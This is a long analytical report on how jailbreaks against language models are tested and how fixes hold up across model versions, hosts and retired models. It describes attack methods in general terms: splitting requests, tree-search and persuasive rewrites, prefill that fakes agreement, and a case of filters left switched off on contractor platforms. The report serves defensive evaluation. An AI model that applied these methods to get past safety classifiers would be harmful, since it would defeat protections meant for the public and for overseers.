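Anthropic's statement depends on the system card's definition of a universal jailbreak, which is one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. Those tasks include writing ransomware and breaking into a target system, and some take the model many steps. The model didn't reliably complete long tasks with the institute's jailbreak, so the jailbreak didn't qualify. But it worked on questions from more than one area of hacking, and it might have counted under the looser definition in Anthropic's January paper, which requires a jailbreak to work on only a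 majority of the target questions. The institute didn't publish a score that would settle this.

It is reasonable to worry most about long tasks, since an attacker who only gets answers to separate questions still has a lot of work to do. The institute was making progress on long tasks too. It described its results as interim when Fable 5 came out, and was still modifying the attack to work on complete tasks. Anthropic's June 30 post doesn't include any later result from the institute, so readers can't tell whether the modified attack succeeded. Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They lasted a few hours against single questions and at least two days against complete tasks.

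The institute warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The hours each model lasted are therefore not a reliable way to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.5.

The reward programs are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Most of the 1,000 hours of testing that CyberScoop reported for Fable 5 were spent attacking Opus 4.8 with the same classifier and a slightly different probe. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker could do both, and so could Anthropic's automated attacker, which completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's default safeguards. It completed 5% on Fable 5, and that drop is probably the best evidence that the new safeguards were an improvement, though Anthropic says many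 of the tasks were simple.

Before the launch, another outside company, ALICE, couldn't get a model with similar safeguards to complete any of its assigned tasks, but it noticed that borderline requests, which could serve either attack or defense, were blocked inconsistently. Amazon's researchers found an inconsistency of this kind within days of the launch, which makes ALICE's observation look more significant in hindsight. The tests had concentrated on whether people could make the model carry out an attack, while the government reacted to a much more borderline finding.

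### What Anthropic allowed later

In August, Anthropic began to give defenders other ways to use Mythos 5, the less restricted model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the model was available in Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for people to review. This lets customers benefit from the model's abilities without letting them ask it for anything they like.

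The larger change came with Fable 5.1 on September 1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version, its safeguards allow any user to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. They still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form people install, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. They also still block the development of working exploits.

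Fable 5.1 should therefore agree to review source code for security flaws, which Fable 5 refused to do in Amazon's test. The new rules also allow part of what came afterwards. When the testing company Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrated them, Anthropic counted this as permitted use. Anthropic had trained a classifier in June to block similar behavior, but less than three months later it decided that much of this behavior didn't need blocking.

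This supports Moussouris's view of what should have been blocked. Fable 5.1 also blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, and Anthropic says its revised policy is one reason. Fable 5.1 still blocks more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic kept a wider margin for the more capable one.

Testers have found ways around the newer safeguards, with limited results. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or the goal. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, but a second, weaker model had to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1, though it doesn't report testing this.

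Like Amazon's method, this kind is hard to fix because Anthropic wants to allow each individual request. A classifier would have to recognize the attack from the combination of requests, and some of the testers' requests were in separate conversations. Reviewing each account's logs has a better chance of connecting them.

Anthropic also changed its wording. In June it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September it said that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, using a severity scale it had proposed in July. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, and effective on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. The September statement could therefore be true even if someone had found a universal jailbreak that was difficult to discover or use.

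## Old attacks rerun on new model versions

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two months after it restored Fable 5, and any new version can be vulnerable to a jailbreak that an earlier one resisted. Researchers look for such regressions by running the same attacks on several versions. Of four studies that did this in 2026, one found that attacks succeeded less often on newer models, while the other three found some newer versions that were easier to jailbreak. The results differ partly because some researchers sent identical prompts to every version, while others reused only a method for generating new prompts for each version.

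### Identical prompts

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 prompts to two generations of multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from four developers. Twenty-six professional testers wrote the prompts, which sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half were text only, and the other half made equivalent requests with an image, for example by putting the harmful words inside the picture. People who didn't know which model had written an answer rated its harmfulness from 1 to 5, for a total of 82,256 ratings. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the older and the newer model.

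| Older and newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 19%, 27% | 9%, 27% | 30%, 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9%, 19% | 5%, 19% | 12%, 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 62%, 55% | 61%, 50% | 63%, 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 39%, 34% | 47%, 35% | 31%, 33% |

Attacks succeeded more often overall on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o because prompts with images succeeded three times as often. Text-only prompts succeeded slightly less often. Alibaba's newer models improved on images but got slightly worse on text. Studies of text jailbreaks and image jailbreaks can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two models and both be correct.

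These numbers need some caution. Some of the older models' rates differ between the paper's body and its appendix table. For GPT-4o on text, the rate is 4.3% in the body and 30% in the appendix. The table above uses the appendix rates because they match the overall changes that Ford and colleagues report. The panel of raters also changed, from 17 to 12. A stricter second panel would make every newer model look worse, but two of the four improved, so strictness alone can't explain the results. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each rater was, the increases on image prompts remained for GPT and Claude, but Claude's increase on text prompts was too small to distinguish from chance.

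By contrast, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailMeter* that published jailbreaks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. They applied 11 jailbreak methods, including DAN prompts, past-tense rewording and several attacks that run over many messages, to 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories such as violence and self-harm. They sent the resulting 660 prompts to 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. A small model they had trained as a judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete and addressed the original question.

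But the test favored the newer models. Huang and colleagues built the prompts with the help of Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini, used one of those two as the target for methods that refine their prompts against a model, and did not revise the prompts for the newer models. Developers had also had time to train on the 11 methods, which were all public. The result is good evidence that published jailbreaks become less effective over time, but it doesn't show much about how hard it would be to find a new one.

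Some models also resist an attack because they can't follow it. Huang and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on small models than on large ones because the small models lost track of complicated instructions and gave irrelevant answers. Suppose a jailbreak asks the model to decode a scrambled request and then answer it. A weak model decodes it wrongly and gives a harmless reply, which the tester records as a failed attack. A more capable successor decodes the request and answers it. The attack's success rate goes up, although the developer may not have weakened any safeguard. A tester can check for this by disguising a harmless request the same way. If the model fails to answer it, the model probably didn't understand the disguise.

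### Methods that adapt to the version

Attacks that adapt can succeed on models that have become almost immune to fixed prompts, so rerunning old prompts alone can make a model seem nearly impossible to jailbreak. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco tested both kinds of attack on the same 7,826 harmful requests. On Fable 5, six fixed templates together produced 17 successes. Tree search, in which an attacking model tries several rewordings, drops the weak ones and develops the rest, produced 393. On Opus 4.8, the templates produced 80 successes and tree search produced 667.

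In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen with three automated jailbreak methods. GPTFuzz randomly alters human-written jailbreak templates. PAIR uses an attacking model to rewrite its prompt based on the target's reply. The third method was tree search. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge the answers and averaged the results of three runs.

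In their work on the DAN prompts, Shen and colleagues found that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused most jailbreak prompts that earlier versions had accepted. Liu and colleagues also found that version the most resistant of the three they tested, but its January 2024 successor, less than three months later, had lost some of that resistance.

GPT-4 had a similar setback. Its January 2024 version refused the most under all three methods, but the April version did worse against GPTFuzz than the other three. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o was generally more resistant than the earlier ones. Among the open-weight models, the chat version of the smallest Llama 3 resisted GPTFuzz less well than its Llama 2 counterpart but did better against the other two methods. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 was the best of its line at refusing forbidden questions asked plainly, but worse than earlier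 versions when the same questions were put inside a jailbreak.

Liu and colleagues conclude that updates don't consistently make models more robust. Their conclusion covers jailbreaks as well as two other problems, misclassifying altered text and choosing false answers over true ones. The record on jailbreaks alone is mixed but somewhat better.

Franco's study shows how much a small update can change. It began in June 2026 with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The study tested all three models with tree search and a simpler method, in which an attacking model rewrites the request only once to make it more persuasive. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

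| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, one persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success rate, both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One rewrite, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

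A single persuasive rewrite worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on its direct predecessor, Fable 5. Tree search also worked more often on Fable 5.1, but more than half of that increase came from the model replying to more of the prompts. When the models did reply, tree search had fairly similar success rates on both. A higher reply rate can't explain the increase for persuasive rewrites.

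However, Franco also changed the attacker, using an older Qwen model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success of both methods by a similar amount, and it didn't. This argument isn't fully convincing, because a single-attempt method depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while tree search can recover from a bad first attempt. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than its size. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would settle whether the attacker explains the change, but Franco hasn't done this.

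A single average per version hides differences between types of request. On requests that endanger children, tree search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5% with Fable 5.1, an improvement that a stronger attacker can't explain. On cybersecurity requests, tree search succeeded about 1% of the time against both Fable models, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.8. But on requests for help with psychological manipulation, the two methods together succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1.

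The UK AI Security Institute's testers adapt more than any automated method, because they keep trying new ideas until something works. Davies reported that the time they took to find a universal jailbreak rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between models released six months apart, a factor of about 42. The UK government rounded this to "roughly 40-fold" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its announcement of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

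This is encouraging, but the two times measure slightly different things. The testers broke the first model with an attack that was already public, so ten minutes is roughly how long it took to apply a known jailbreak. The second model evidently took them much more work. The factor of 40 therefore combines the failure of an old attack with the difficulty of finding a new one. It also comes from only one pair of models. Davies said some of the latest models from different companies took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The institute's later result on GPT-5.5, a universal jailbreak within six hours in April 2026, doesn't suggest that the time has kept growing at the same pace, though that test may have covered different subjects.

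Davies credits the improvement to deliberate work by the companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to smarter models. He compared models' scores on GPQA's science questions with their resistance to attack in a public competition. According to the summary of Davies's talk, the correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. If he is right, greater capability alone won't make a new version safer, and a developer that stops working on a safeguard can't count on it to work in the next release.

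### When the judge decides the trend

Two judges can look at the same answers and disagree about whether a new version is better. Suppose a tester runs the same 100 attacks on the March and September versions of Alder, the invented model from the first section, with these results:

| Version | Refusals | Vague answers | Usable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 65 | 30 | 5 |

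In the September version, the attack's success rate rose from 20% to 35% if the judge counts everything except a refusal, but fell from 15% to 5% if only usable instructions are counted. Both calculations are correct. The second is more relevant to how much harm this version could do, while the first is a useful warning that it has become more willing to engage with dangerous requests.

In Franco's study, whether the newer model looked safer depended on how many of five votes were required to count an answer as harmful. With one vote required, attacks succeeded on 10.39% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 9.91% against the newer Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 looks slightly safer. With four votes required for the same answers, the rates are 5.76% and 8.19%, and Fable 5.1 looks clearly worse. Only the claim that Fable 5 was the most resistant of the three models holds at every threshold.

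The automated judges that researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak worked differ widely. Huang and colleagues had people label 330 answers, none of them an obvious refusal, and then ran existing automated judges on the same answers. The paper's accuracy figures imply that people counted 73 of the answers, or 22%, as complete responses to the harmful question. The judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark flagged about 92% of the answers, while the judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark flagged about 8%.

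Upgrading the model behind a judge can also change its verdicts. When Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT's instructions on GPT-5.1 instead of a weaker model, the judge correctly identified none of the successful attacks. A company that moved its judge to the latest model could see the measured attack success rate fall sharply between two rounds of testing and wrongly conclude that it had fixed its jailbreaks.

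Differences in how the two studies judged answers may explain some of the conflict between Huang's results and Ford's. Huang and colleagues required a complete answer, while Ford and colleagues asked people how harmful each answer was, and an incomplete answer can still do some harm. A newer model that refuses less often but gives milder answers would tend to look safer under Huang's rule and less safe under Ford's. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has applied one group's rule to the other group's answers.

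### How a version loses a fix

The simplest way to lose a fix is to start again from a new base model, one that has had no safety training. The developer then has to train every old refusal into it again, which is one possible explanation for the return of Inception. This follows from how refusal training works, but none of these studies shows that it caused a particular regression. Ford and colleagues tested the models through APIs and say they can't attribute the changes to any part of the training.

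Later training can also weaken refusals that a model has already learned. The experimental evidence for this comes from outside the companies. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Qi, Zeng and others, which reports in its title that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". Liu and colleagues tested the reverse, the effect of safety training on other abilities. After they trained a small Qwen 2 model on about 20,000 safety examples, it was better at resisting all three jailbreak methods but worse at three ordinary text-classification tasks. Training for better coding or friendlier conversation probably sometimes damages refusals in the same accidental way, but no developer has published a case in which it traced a returned jailbreak to such training.

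Evidence from released models best supports a third cause, a deliberate reduction in false refusals. In Ford's study, the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, and attacks on both succeeded more often. Qwen refused slightly more often, and attacks on it succeeded less often. Pixtral doesn't fit this pattern, because it refused slightly less often and attacks on it still succeeded less often. With only four pairs of models, the pattern is only suggestive. The paper is also inconsistent about how much refusals dropped. Its text says that Claude models refused the most in both generations, but one of its tables gives GPT-4o the highest refusal rate by far.

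The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks well but was difficult to use. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it often ignored the required answer format and correctly labeled sentences as positive or negative only 18.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the previous version and 74.2% for the next one, released in January 2024. OpenAI had good reason to make the model less restrictive, and the January version was both easier to use and easier to jailbreak. Liu and colleagues suspect a trade-off between usability and jailbreak resistance, but OpenAI hasn't explained the change.

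Jailbreaks returned in Fable 5.1, which replied to many more of Franco's prompts. Anthropic says it narrowed what the model's cyber safeguards block, but that change doesn't seem to explain the biggest increases in success rates. Those were in areas it didn't cover, such as psychological manipulation, white-collar crime and violent content, while the cyber success rate for the two methods together rose only from 0.28% to 1.17%. Anthropic may have reduced refusals in those other areas too, or some other part of the training may be responsible.

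The fourth cause is a missing or loosened filter. In Franco's table, Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attacks. If filters produced those blanks, removing the filters would expose whatever the weights would have answered. But none of the studies documents a regression caused by a dropped filter, and an outside tester, who can't see the filters, would have trouble proving one.

### Building a regression test set

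Software companies keep a test for every bug they fix and run all the tests before each release, so that an old bug can't return unnoticed. With a regression test set for jailbreaks, a developer likewise saves each jailbreak it fixes and runs it on every later version. OpenAI did something similar before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

To rerun an old attack on a new model version, the developer needs the whole conversation, the system prompt, the settings and the model's answers from before and after the fix, not just the saved prompt. It should also test variants of the attack, and send the harmful requests without the jailbreak to check whether the new version has simply become more permissive. Sending harmless requests inside the same jailbreak shows whether the model can follow the attack at all. It also reveals a fix that works by refusing anything that looks unusual, as the November 2023 version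 of GPT-3.5 did.

The developer should run the same tests on the old and new versions and score the answers with the same judge, even if a better judge has become available. To change judges, it can save the old answers and have the new judge score both sets. It should also test each version with and without its filters. If a jailbreak works on the new weights but a classifier blocks it, customers of that deployment are protected for now, and the developer knows that the fix depends entirely on the classifier.

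Small changes in a jailbreak's success rate can be due to chance. Suppose an old jailbreak succeeds twice in 200 tries on the previous version and eight times in 200 on the new one. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, at least eight of the ten successes would still fall on the new version about 5% of the time. In a set of 100 saved jailbreaks, a few could look like regressions by chance alone, so the developer should rerun those with more tries before it delays a release or announces a problem.

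Testing only before a release can miss changes made afterwards. Liu and colleagues ran classification tests every week on OpenAI's API, using the undated model name for GPT-3.5. Scores shifted noticeably between February 12 and 19, 2024. OpenAI had switched that name from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version on February 16. Liu and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the weekly tests because they would have taken too much time, but a short set of saved jailbreaks could catch such a switch.

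Even a good regression set eventually becomes too easy, because developers train on its attacks, intentionally or not. It then measures how well a model has learned those attacks, which can be misleading. In Franco's results, fixed templates had success rates close to zero on models that tree search could still break. A developer therefore needs the saved attacks to check whether an old fix has been lost, along with fresh, adaptive attacks to check whether the model has become harder to attack in general.

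### What the MLCommons benchmark adds

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published by the industry consortium MLCommons in October 2026, gives outsiders a way to compare companies. It sends models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, both plainly and inside jailbreaks. The difference between the two rates of unsafe answers is the "resilience gap". For requests about violent crime, the eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers 1.56% of the time when asked plainly and 16.67% of the time under attack, a gap of 15 percentage points. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Because the rates under attack are similar, a tester who measured only those would miss that jailbreaks caused almost all of the failures on violent crime but no net increase in failures on sexual content.

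MLCommons also keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train on them, but lets authorized auditors inspect them. However, the 264 underlying requests come from a public practice set. MLCommons plans to draw them from a private set in future editions. It tuned the attacks by choosing the settings that worked best on three models. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight models it graded, and MLCommons acknowledges that this may have made that model look worse than it is.

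The MLCommons benchmark can't yet show whether models are improving. The average gap fell from 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between the two versions and warns against reading the drop as progress. The three smallest models in version 1.0 still had an average gap of about 21 points. To measure a trend, MLCommons would have to run the same attacks on older and newer versions of the same models and use the same judge for all of them.

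It would also need a better judge. When MLCommons compared its automated judge with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because then even a model that gave only safe answers would have 37.9% of them reported as unsafe, and the benchmark's rate under attack was only 18.65%. Presumably the answers that people labeled were harder to judge than the typical answer, since many answers are plain refusals. So nobody knows the judge's error rate on the actual results, and it could differ between two versions of a model that phrase their refusals differently. MLCommons is withholding each model's results by category until it can publish them with margins of error.

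## Pinned versions, retired models and other hosts

Even a fix that holds in every new version of a model doesn't protect customers who keep using an old one. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI still sold access to two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, a model that Luo and Han had jailbroken on nearly all their test requests. Whether a fix reaches an old version depends on where the developer made the fix and which company runs the copy.

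### Why customers pin a version

A company that builds a product on a language model tests it against a specific version of the model. A newer version may be better overall but format its answers differently, cost more, or refuse something the product needs. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. In regulated fields such as medicine, a company may also have to document its tests again.

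The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted most jailbreak prompts, but it was much worse than its predecessor at labeling sentences as positive or negative. A company that used the model to sort customer reviews would have been right to stay with the older version, but would have remained vulnerable to the old jailbreaks.

An old jailbreak on GPT-4o helps an attacker less than the same jailbreak on a leading model would, at least with hacking or weapons. But some pinned versions are now very capable. Anthropic still serves Fable 5 alongside versions 5.1 and 5.2, and doesn't plan to retire it before June 9, 2027.

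### Notice periods and retirement dates

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. The minimum is three months for specialized variants and image models, and previews may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can move faster if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models and lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on November 23, 2026, that it would retire the model on January 22, 2027.

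Both companies call a model "deprecated" once they have announced its retirement, but it keeps working until the retirement date, even if it has a well-known jailbreak.

OpenAI's six months' notice isn't guaranteed either. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027, three months later. It didn't say whether it was relying on the safety exception.

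Neither company promises in these rules to apply safety fixes to dated versions. OpenAI's exception lets it remove a model sooner but doesn't commit it to repairing one. Anthropic defines "legacy" models as those that will get no more updates, which implies that active models do get some. But it doesn't say there what counts as an update, and in early December it listed no model as legacy.

Model names without dates cause some confusion. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated version of the model, and whether switching to the undated name was a safe way to migrate. OpenAI now lists both names for shutdown on December 11, 2026. Even while an undated name still works, OpenAI may point it at different weights, as it did with GPT-3.5 in February 2024. A customer who uses the undated name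 may therefore get a fix or a regression without asking for it.

### Which fixes reach the old weights

Later refusal training doesn't change a dated version of a model, but the developer can still retrain a text classifier, ban accounts and review logs, whichever version people use.

Anthropic described such a process in October 2024, in plans it published alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It would regularly update its classifiers with newly discovered jailbreaks. If it couldn't patch a jailbreak immediately, it could adjust the model's prompting to reinforce the safety limits. Prompting changes can also apply to a pinned version, though added instructions may change harmless answers too.

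Pinning a version therefore doesn't keep its behavior fixed. A customer who tested Fable 5 on debugging in its first week and tried again in July would have had harmless requests blocked more often, because Anthropic had added the new cyber classifier in between, even though the weights were the same. The companies' notice periods apply to models and not to filters, so a customer may get no warning of such a change.

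Old versions can also lack newer kinds of classifier. Classifiers that read a model's activations need separate training for each model, so the developer would have to do extra work on a version it intends to shut down. OpenAI's retirement rules don't commit the company to that work.

### An API option that some hosts closed

A provider can also fix a jailbreak by removing the feature it depends on. Some APIs offer prefill, which lets a developer write the start of a reply for the model to continue. Developers use it to get answers in a fixed format or to skip an introduction. An attacker can use it to begin the reply as though the model had agreed to a forbidden request. Refusal training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply, according to a 2024 paper by Qi and others, so a model that appears to have already agreed is more likely to continue.

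Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested 14 variants of this technique, making 420 attempts on each model to get either malicious code or the app's hidden system prompt. The table shows the results for models that Do accessed through cloud companies.

| Model | Host | Prefill accepted? | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 15.7% |
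| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | No | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | No | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Amazon Bedrock | No | 0% |

Those three models scored zero because the requests never reached them, so the zeros aren't evidence that the models resisted the attack. Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest example. Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs other companies' models, rejected every attempt. But Do also cites a 77.1% success rate on the same model from Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, who named the technique and tested it where they could use prefill. The two tests used different requests, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but Bedrock's protection clearly came from a rule about the format of requests and not from the model's weights.

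OpenAI's own API refuses prefill, but GPT-4o was exposed to it on Azure, a host that OpenAI doesn't run. When a developer asked OpenAI for prefill, an engineer there replied that it was "so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Do's prefill requests went through on Azure, and 6 of 420 attempts succeeded. The requests passed through a proxy, an intermediary program that might have altered them, so a direct test on Azure would be better evidence.

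The success rates are less informative than the column showing which hosts accepted prefill. Do doesn't report how often the same requests worked without prefill, so some of the successes might have happened anyway. One of the successes on GPT-4o was a textbook code snippet that makes a web page display a message. Revealing a system prompt can embarrass a company, but it usually does much less harm than help with weapons or hacking, which developers worry about most.

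Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude 4.6 but left it available on earlier models. This avoided breaking customers' software that depended on prefill, but it also left those models exposed to attacks that use it. Anthropic has been reducing this exposure by retiring the older models. It retired Sonnet 4 in June 2026, and once it retires Opus 4.5 in January, Haiku 4.5 will be the only model from before Claude 4.6 on the platforms that Anthropic operates.

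Anthropic could instead remove an option from every model at once by releasing a new version of its API. It did this in October 2026 with the settings that control how random an answer is, though it described them as outdated rather than as a safety risk. Earlier API versions still accept those settings for older models, so customers can keep an old option by staying on an old API version, much as they can keep old weights by pinning a model.

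Blocking prefill leaves the underlying weakness in place, and Anthropic still measures it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes a bug in an early stage of training Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bug made the model roughly twice as susceptible to harmful replies written in its name as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before it. If Anthropic had relied only on blocking prefill, anyone who later ran the weights on a system that accepted prefill would have found the model more susceptible.

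### Biology filters off for eleven months

The same risk report, from August 2026, disclosed a much larger difference between deployments, this time inside Anthropic, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

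The cause was a software flag, meant for internal use, on traffic from these platforms. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. So nobody noticed from the usual reports that the filters weren't working, and Anthropic could investigate only by going back to the raw transcripts.

A contractor on these platforms had to jailbreak only the refusals trained into the model's weights, not the classifiers. Whenever Anthropic retrained its biology classifiers during those months, the improvement had no effect on them. A test of the public service would have missed this gap, because the classifiers were working on that service. thezvi concludes that someone who reports getting around a classifier may have used a route that the classifier didn't cover.

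Anthropic's 2024 plans allowed weaker safeguards in special cases such as safety testing, but only after careful vetting of the partner, which Anthropic called "a compensating control". On the feedback platforms, outside vendors did the vetting, and many had no screening that could stop a malicious applicant. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have been hired, for example for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

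To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the red-teaming exercises. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

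That conclusion is plausible, but the review was least thorough for red-teaming transcripts, where misuse would have been easiest to hide. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, and Anthropic thought an attacker could have got a red-teaming job. If a tenth of the red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of it only about 4% of the time. The sample is therefore good evidence against widespread misuse, but it can't rule out misuse by one or two people, which is mostly what a biological weapons safeguard is meant to prevent. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the right transcripts.

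Anthropic corrected its February 2026 risk report, which hadn't considered the feedback platforms, and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

A second failure occurred on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks with no blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Review records were missing for the larger gap, but Anthropic had logs of what these contractors did. According to thezvi, it checked the logs and judged the risk to be low.

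Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards than intended. Such controls address the cause more directly than a better classifier would. But each company also needs to test its safeguards on every route people use to reach a model, including those customers never see.

### What retirement ends

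GPT-4o has been retiring in stages for most of 2026, so its jailbreaks still mattered after the first stage in February. OpenAI planned to remove the model from ChatGPT's menu on February 13, when it accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic, but kept it in the API, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (ypyl, 2026). On Azure, Microsoft's retirement dates are March 31 for standard deployments and October 1 for other types, according to the tracking page *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. OpenAI's own API will stop serving the dated versions in January 2027. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity.

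Anthropic's retirement dates cover only the platforms it operates. Amazon Bedrock sets its own dates. Google Cloud has two versions of the Claude service, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, and only the first follows Anthropic's dates. Hosts can also drop a model early. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the removal of Claude Opus 4 from its data platform for May 1, six weeks before Anthropic retired the model. The cloud company DigitalOcean normally emails customers only 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust this to match the developer's schedule.

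Hosts can also differ when a developer brings a model back. After the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic restored Fable 5 with its new classifier on its own services first and said that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow as quickly as possible.

Retirement also makes old fixes harder to check. Anthropic's platforms no longer offer any Claude version released before CERT/CC published its note on Inception in April 2025. To find out whether Kuszmar's prompts worked on those versions, an outsider would need a host that still offers one. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative studies among the downsides of retirement.

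Some customers have trained their own variants of a model through the developer's fine-tuning service. A variant starts from the old model's weights, so it may keep that model's weaknesses, and the extra training may also have weakened some refusals. OpenAI shuts these variants down when it retires the model they were built on. It is also closing the service to new training jobs, and existing customers can't start any after January 6, 2027. Customers who never had the weights can't run their variants elsewhere, so in this case retirement does remove the old jailbreaks from use.

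The developer usually still has a retired model's weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its past models for the long term and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point. This would help researchers and people who miss a particular model. But the models' refusal behavior would be the same as when they were retired, so Anthropic would need to put current filters around them. Retirement doesn't affect downloaded copies of open-weight models.

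### When an upgrade breaks the product

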